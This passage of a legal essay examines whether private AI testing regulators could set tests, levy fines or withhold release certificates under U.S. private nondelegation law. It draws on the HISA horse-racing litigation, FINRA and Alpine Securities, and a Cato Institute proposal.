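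The Fifth Circuit also discussed a 1996 case, *Perot v. FEC*, that is more useful for assessing a vague target. The Federal Election Commission had let nonprofit groups stage candidates' debates if they chose the participants by "pre-established objective criteria", which each group could pick for itself. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule because the Commission still decided what "objective" meant, and a group that went ahead without asking for the Commission's opinion did so at its own risk. A tester that had to interpret "high confidence" would be in a similar position if the expert group could rule on its tests. The comparison is imperfect because a debate organiser decides who may take part in its own event, while a tester sets conditions for another company's product.

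HISA's history shows how much power over the rules an agency needs. The Authority drafts racing rules and sends them to the FTC, which publishes them for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject them. Under the original Act, the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute and with rules it had already approved, even if it disagreed with the policy. It told people who objected to a horseshoe rule that it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit struck down the Act in 2022 because the FTC could not review the Authority's policy choices. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules.

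The Sixth Circuit then accepted the rule-making provisions in 2023, and the Eighth and Fifth Circuits followed in 2024. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told all three to reconsider their decisions in light of *Consumers' Research*, as reported in Horse Racing Nation's *Supreme Court returns HISA cases to lower courts for review*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again that December. Chief Judge Sutton found that the Authority lacked the final say over rule-making, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025).

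The Fifth Circuit reaffirmed its view of the rule-making in June 2026. Texas had pointed out that the FTC, unlike the FCC with the company in *Consumers' Research*, doesn't appoint the Authority's directors or approve its budget. Judge Duncan thought this mattered far less than the FTC's final say over "the content of any rule before it ever takes effect".

Congress copied the 2022 amendment from the law that lets the SEC rewrite the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Hadfield and Freedman cite as a precedent. Hadfield and Clark's proposal, by contrast, gives government power over a private regulator's licence but no express power to change its rules.

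### A new test overnight

Suppose a licensed tester learns of a new way to get AI models to give instructions for making a toxin. It adds a test overnight, and a client's model fails. The client cannot release the model until it passes. Whether the tester has made a rule without public authority depends on the agency's powers.

If the agency must approve each test, a new test is only a proposal until it does, and the client may release its model in the meantime. This arrangement is the safest in court. It follows *Sunshine Anthracite* and the amended HISA, and under *Consumers' Research* it does not matter if the agency approves nearly everything it receives. But the model may be on sale with a known weakness while the agency decides. Sixty days, the period in HISA, would be far too long. Publishing the test for comment, as HISA requires for racing rules, would also reveal to attackers what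 to try.

Congress could reduce the delay by letting qualified officials approve a test confidentially within a day, since the cases do not require a long review. The agency could also approve a testing protocol in advance and let the tester add new attacks within it. The protocol might specify the toxins, the attacker's assumed skill and the pass mark. The tester would then be applying a public rule, although a court might still ask how much judgement the protocol allowed.

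If the agency can override a new test only after it is issued, the test binds the client at once, and the outcome in court is uncertain. The horsemen similarly argued that under HISA the FTC could change only rules that the Authority had already issued, so people might have to obey a bad rule until the FTC fixed it. The Fifth Circuit replied that the FTC had 60 days to consider a rule beforehand and could postpone its effective date. It added that the horsemen had brought a facial challenge, which claims that a law is invalid in all its applications, and that a possible gap in timing could not prove such a claim. Anyone the gap actually harmed could sue over that particular case.

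The AI company would be that plaintiff, and the statute it challenged would lack the advance review on which the court relied. It would have a good chance in the Fifth Circuit. The Sixth Circuit might be more receptive to the government, because in 2023 it stressed the FTC's later authority to change any rule for any reason. But the Act it upheld also required advance approval. The arrangement causes no delay when a new danger appears, but it can be slow to correct a mistake. To change a racing rule, the FTC normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments, and a similar process could hold up a safe model for months. That harm would be reduced if a new test lapsed after a few days unless the agency adopted it, but the test would still bind the client before any official had approved it.

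If the agency reviews only the licence, the test binds immediately and no official can reverse it for the client. The agency could revoke the tester's licence, but it would have little reason to, because an unnecessarily strict tester still meets the target and an audit of outcomes would not detect the problem. The client would have to find another tester. This arrangement is the fastest but legally the weakest. The Fifth Circuit found the FTC's control inadequate under the original HISA, even though the FTC examined every rule before it took effect.

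The objection therefore succeeds if government controls only the licence, unless a court accepts that the requirements are voluntary because firms can switch regulators. It fails if every binding requirement needs public approval first. Hadfield and Clark's proposal leaves some room for a design in between, because government could attach conditions to a licence. A condition requiring a tester to withdraw any test at the agency's request would let the agency override tests, but it would not require the agency to approve them in advance.

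### Regulators paid by a client's rivals

Public approval would also help with *Carter Coal*'s concern about adverse interests. A tester does not sell AI models, so it has no direct reason to hold back a client's business. But if it earned most of its income from two large developers, it might add a test that they can already pass and a smaller rival cannot. For due process, Volokh asks whether the rule-maker has anything to gain by choosing one standard over another. This tester would gain if the added test helped it keep its largest clients.

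A company would probably need evidence of such a motive to win. The horsemen argued that under *Carter Coal* it was enough that a private regulator's interests "may be" adverse to theirs. The Fifth Circuit rejected their claim because HISA bars people with financial interests in the horses it covers, and various industry officials and suppliers, from the Authority's board. The horsemen also offered no evidence beyond committee members' biographies, which did not prove that anyone stood to profit.

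Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators' independence will need close attention, but they do not draft conflict-of-interest rules. California's new law offers a partial model. It allows a verification organisation to charge a developer a reasonable market rate for an assessment, but not a fee that depends on the result. The law does not limit the share of an organisation's income that comes from one developer, so it does not directly address the problem of a tester that depends on two large clients.

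Ownership could create a more direct conflict. Hadfield and Clark hope that people will leave AI companies to found private regulators, because they know the technology best. Some may still own shares in their former employers, and would then be setting requirements for those companies' competitors. A rule like the one in the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act (HISA) would make them sell the shares first.

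## Whether government supervision reaches fines and exclusions

A government can supervise a private regulator closely and still have no control over how it treats a particular company. Hadfield and Clark describe in detail how officials would audit a regulator's results and revoke its licence, but their proposal gives officials almost no way to review and block individual decisions, such as a fine or a refused certificate.

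Audits are a poor substitute for that kind of review, because an unfair regulator can still meet its outcome targets. Even if officials revoked the regulator's licence, a wrongly fined client would not get its money back. Courts have recently considered the same gap in horse racing and the securities industry.

### The split over HISA's enforcement powers

When Congress gave the FTC final authority over racing rules, it left enforcement to the private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority. The Authority can subpoena records, search premises, impose fines and bans, and sue for injunctions. It must hire another private body to handle doping cases. An administrative law judge, who hears cases within an agency, can review a penalty afresh, and the FTC can then do the same. But the penalty applies immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

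The Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026. In one case, a veterinarian had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban. The judge accepted that the veterinarian had bought the substance long before it was banned and forgotten about it, but upheld the penalty. The FTC declined to review the case.

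The Fifth Circuit cited this case in June 2026 when it held that HISA's enforcement provisions violate the private nondelegation doctrine. Judge Duncan reasoned that investigating, searching, charging and fining someone are all enforcement, and that the Authority can do all of them before the FTC has any say. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and issue tickets that the police later review. Anyone would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. Some cases also never reach a final public decision, such as that of a person who settled during her appeal after the Authority had fined her $55,000 and banned her for 48 months. When the Authority sues for an injunction, the FTC has no role before or after the filing.

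The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court held that the Authority is subordinate enough to survive a facial challenge, because an administrative law judge and potentially the FTC can review every sanction. The court added that the FTC could use its rule-making power to restrict investigations, give suspects more procedural rights or make the Authority ask permission before any enforcement action.

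The Fifth Circuit rejected the second argument because HISA itself divides enforcement between the FTC and the private bodies, and an agency cannot rewrite a statute by making a rule. A future Congress could avoid this disagreement by writing the agency's power to approve penalties into the statute.

The dispute over later review is harder to resolve, because each side can draw on *Consumers' Research*. The case favours the Fifth Circuit in that the private company's figures had no legal effect until the FCC adopted them, whereas the Authority's penalties take effect at once. But the Supreme Court also counted the FCC's power to review the company's actions afresh as evidence that it controlled the company, and the FTC has a similar power over the Authority's sanctions.

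The Eighth Circuit had no ruling in force on this question as of June 2026. In 2024, two judges on a three-judge panel sided with the Sixth Circuit, while Judge Gruender agreed with the Fifth. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2025.

The Supreme Court has so far given few clues about how it would rule. In October 2024 it suspended an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling against HISA's enforcement powers, with only Justice Jackson dissenting. Jenner & Block's commentary *Racing on the Emergency Docket* cautions against reading much into that order. The appeals courts had already split, and no racing in the Fifth Circuit's three states was then under HISA's rules, so the justices had reasons to suspend the ruling whatever they thought of its merits.

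Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to review rulings against them. Oklahoma and two other states are challenging their loss in the Sixth Circuit, according to TDN's *Anti-HISA Lawsuit by Three States Asks for Yet Another Go* (2026). Their petition is No. 25-1325. The federal government's petition, No. 26-201, challenges the Fifth Circuit's decision, arguing among other things that the court misunderstood the FTC's power to oversee the Authority. Both petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026. That month the docket tracker Supreme Court Report estimated a 62 per cent chance that the Court would take the government's case, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical paid petition.

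### Expulsion before review

The Authority defended its powers by comparing itself to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates brokerage firms under the SEC. The Fifth Circuit replied that the SEC has much stronger control over FINRA than the FTC has over the Authority. The SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, take away FINRA's enforcement role, remove its board members for cause and withdraw its recognition, while the FTC has none of these powers over the Authority.

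A regulatory market is stronger than HISA in that government could revoke a private regulator's licence, much as the SEC can withdraw FINRA's recognition. But it is weaker in that a company would have no right to ask an agency to review its fine, a right that people in racing have under HISA.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2024, suggests that general power over a private regulator is not enough if the government cannot review the regulator's most serious decisions before they take effect. FINRA was trying to expel Alpine, a brokerage firm, through an expedited process. The SEC has extensive powers over FINRA, but according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the court thought FINRA likely could not expel Alpine before the SEC reviewed the merits. Most brokers cannot do business without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion can force a firm out of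 the industry.

The court was considering a preliminary injunction, so it decided only what Alpine was likely to prove. The ruling also dealt only with expulsion, so it leaves open whether a private body may collect a fine or impose a short suspension before an agency reviews the penalty. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association (2026) cites *Alpine* as holding that suspensions before government review are unconstitutional. The association has a reason to read the ruling broadly, since the Authority automatically suspends people it charges with certain violations.

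### A fine and a withheld certificate

Suppose a licensed tester finds that a developer's new model gives too much help with making toxins. The developer had promised to fix the same weakness in an earlier model and did not. The tester fines the developer $2 million and withholds the certificate it needs to release the new model. Both decisions take effect immediately, and the statute provides no appeal to an agency.

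The Fifth Circuit would very probably strike down the fine, because a private body investigated the developer and punished it without any official's approval. Allowing the developer to appeal afterwards would not be enough. The withheld certificate would face the same objection, since the tester alone would be keeping the model off the market.

The Sixth Circuit's reasoning would not support the fine either, because the court relied on public review that this statute lacks. Government lawyers could answer that officials have the power to require approval of every fine as a condition of the tester's licence. That might defeat a facial challenge, but this developer would be challenging a fine it had actually received, without the protection of any such condition. If Congress added a fresh review by an agency, the Sixth Circuit would probably accept the fine even though the developer had to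 pay first.

*Alpine* does not settle whether the fine is lawful. It is more useful on the certificate, although withholding a certificate differs from expulsion because the developer can still sell its older models and may be able to find another tester. If the developer's investors were relying on the new model and the only other tester refused to take it on, a court might see little practical difference between withholding the certificate and ordering the developer to leave the market.

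If neither sanction took effect until an agency approved it, the fine would become a recommendation. That should satisfy the Sixth and D.C. Circuits, and it would remove the Fifth Circuit's main objection to the fine. HISA already has a similar rule for deceptive horse sales, under which the Authority may only recommend that the FTC take enforcement action. Duncan cited this provision as proof that Congress knew how to put the FTC in charge.

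The Fifth Circuit might still object to how the tester got its evidence. The court treated compulsory searches and subpoenas as forms of enforcement, so a tester that could force a developer to hand over internal records would need an official's approval for that too. Settlements are another problem, because a developer might pay the tester privately to avoid a public dispute. Congress could have the agency order access to records and approve any settlement. The court noted that the federal government has comparable control over lawsuits that private people bring on its behalf under the False Claims Act. The government can take over such a lawsuit, veto a settlement or dismiss the case.

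Suspending the refusal of a certificate is much harder. If suspension let the developer release the model while the agency decided, the public would be exposed to the danger the test had found. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it works. But if the model has to stay off the market in the meantime, the tester's refusal takes effect immediately, whatever the statute calls it.

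The safest approach would be for the statute itself to prohibit release until an agency issues the certificate. The tester would supply a report, much as actuaries certified insurers' rates in *Rettig*, and the agency would have a few days to decide. To save time, Congress could let a model go on sale as soon as it passes and send only the failures to the agency. A developer could still complain that the tester had decided which models must wait, but that complaint would be much weaker than the one in *Alpine* because the wait would be short and an official would make the final decision.

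### Appointing the people who punish

Even if an agency reviews penalties after a private regulator imposes them, someone may object that the regulator's leaders are in effect federal officers. Gulf Coast Racing, a company that joined the challenge to HISA, argued that the Authority's directors exercise significant federal power and so should be appointed under the Appointments Clause. The Authority's own nominating committee chooses them instead.

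The Fifth Circuit rejected this claim in the same June 2026 decision. It applied the *Lebron* test and found that the Authority is private, because its founders incorporated it under Delaware law and the government does not choose its board. The Appointments Clause therefore did not apply. Gulf Coast warned that Congress could avoid the Clause by giving executive power to private corporations. The court replied that the private nondelegation doctrine would prevent this.

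In a 2007 opinion that supports Gulf Coast, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the Clause covers anyone with significant and continuing federal authority, including private employees. The Fifth Circuit said that only the Supreme Court could adopt that view in place of *Lebron*. Gulf Coast has asked the Court to do so in No. 26-332, and a similar petition reached the Court in October 2024, according to SCOTUSblog. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, likewise argues that HISA's directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers.

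If the Supreme Court agreed, competing private regulators would be hard to set up. The President, a court or a department head would have to appoint anyone at a licensed firm who could impose fines. Investors would be reluctant to fund a company whose leaders the government chose. The firms could argue that their managers hold ordinary company jobs, not positions established by federal law, but this would be less convincing if a statute gave those managers the power to punish. A tester that only made recommendations would have a much better defence, because it would not exercise significant federal authority.

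### A "FINRA for AI"

AI companies and lawmakers have taken up the idea of a private regulator modelled on FINRA. In August 2026 the Cato Institute argued that such a body would exercise public power without accountability if the government supervised it loosely, and that close supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that private regulation was supposed to avoid.

Cato bases the argument on the history of securities regulation. The 1934 securities law largely left stock exchanges to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC before he became a justice and wrote *Sunshine Anthracite*, said government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. But the exchanges did not regulate themselves well enough, and in 1975 Congress expanded the SEC's power to review their discipline, change their rules and enforce the law directly. Cato accepts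 that some of this expansion was justified, and expects a powerful AI regulator to come under the same pressure.

Its solution is to split the work between private bodies and government agencies. Private bodies would compete to audit companies and develop tests, each overseen by an agency that knows the field, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would decide which models the system covers and set minimum standards for testing them. Decisions to compel disclosure, punish a company or block a release would stay with an agency, or take effect only after an agency's prompt and independent review.

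Government review would slow private regulators down, but how much depends on what officials have to review. Because there are so few frontier developers, an agency could review every proposed fine and every failed test without delaying the far more numerous routine checks. This would be harder in AI hiring, where private regulators might oversee thousands of companies. An agency that overruled a tester would also need experts who understood the test, and government is short of them.

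Cato's division between testing and punishment is also unclear when the law requires a developer to pass a test before releasing a model, because failing the test keeps the model off the market even if the tester has no power to punish anyone. The division therefore works only if an agency decides what happens after a failure. Cato allows for this by suggesting fixed deadlines for agency review and rules on whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals.

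The horsemen propose a stricter constitutional standard, under which some powers are too governmental to give to a private body, however closely an agency supervises it. A market in which private firms only tested products would also have a good chance of meeting it, because testing a product for a client is ordinary commercial work.

Most of Hadfield and Clark's market would remain, including the outcome targets, the licences and the duty to hire a private regulator. Their red-teaming example would need only a small change, because they describe the testers' job as finding weaknesses and never mention fines. Investors would still have a reason to fund better tests, because developers would pay for them.

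Private regulators would lose the power to collect fines and impose requirements on their own authority. This would matter more in a field such as self-driving cars, where Hadfield and Clark imagine a regulator that can modify the vehicles' algorithms. That regulator would need the company's consent or an official's approval for each change, or an emergency protocol that the agency had approved in advance. Government would also save less work than Hadfield and Clark hope, because officials could still leave routine checks to five or ten private regulators but would have to judge disputed cases themselves.
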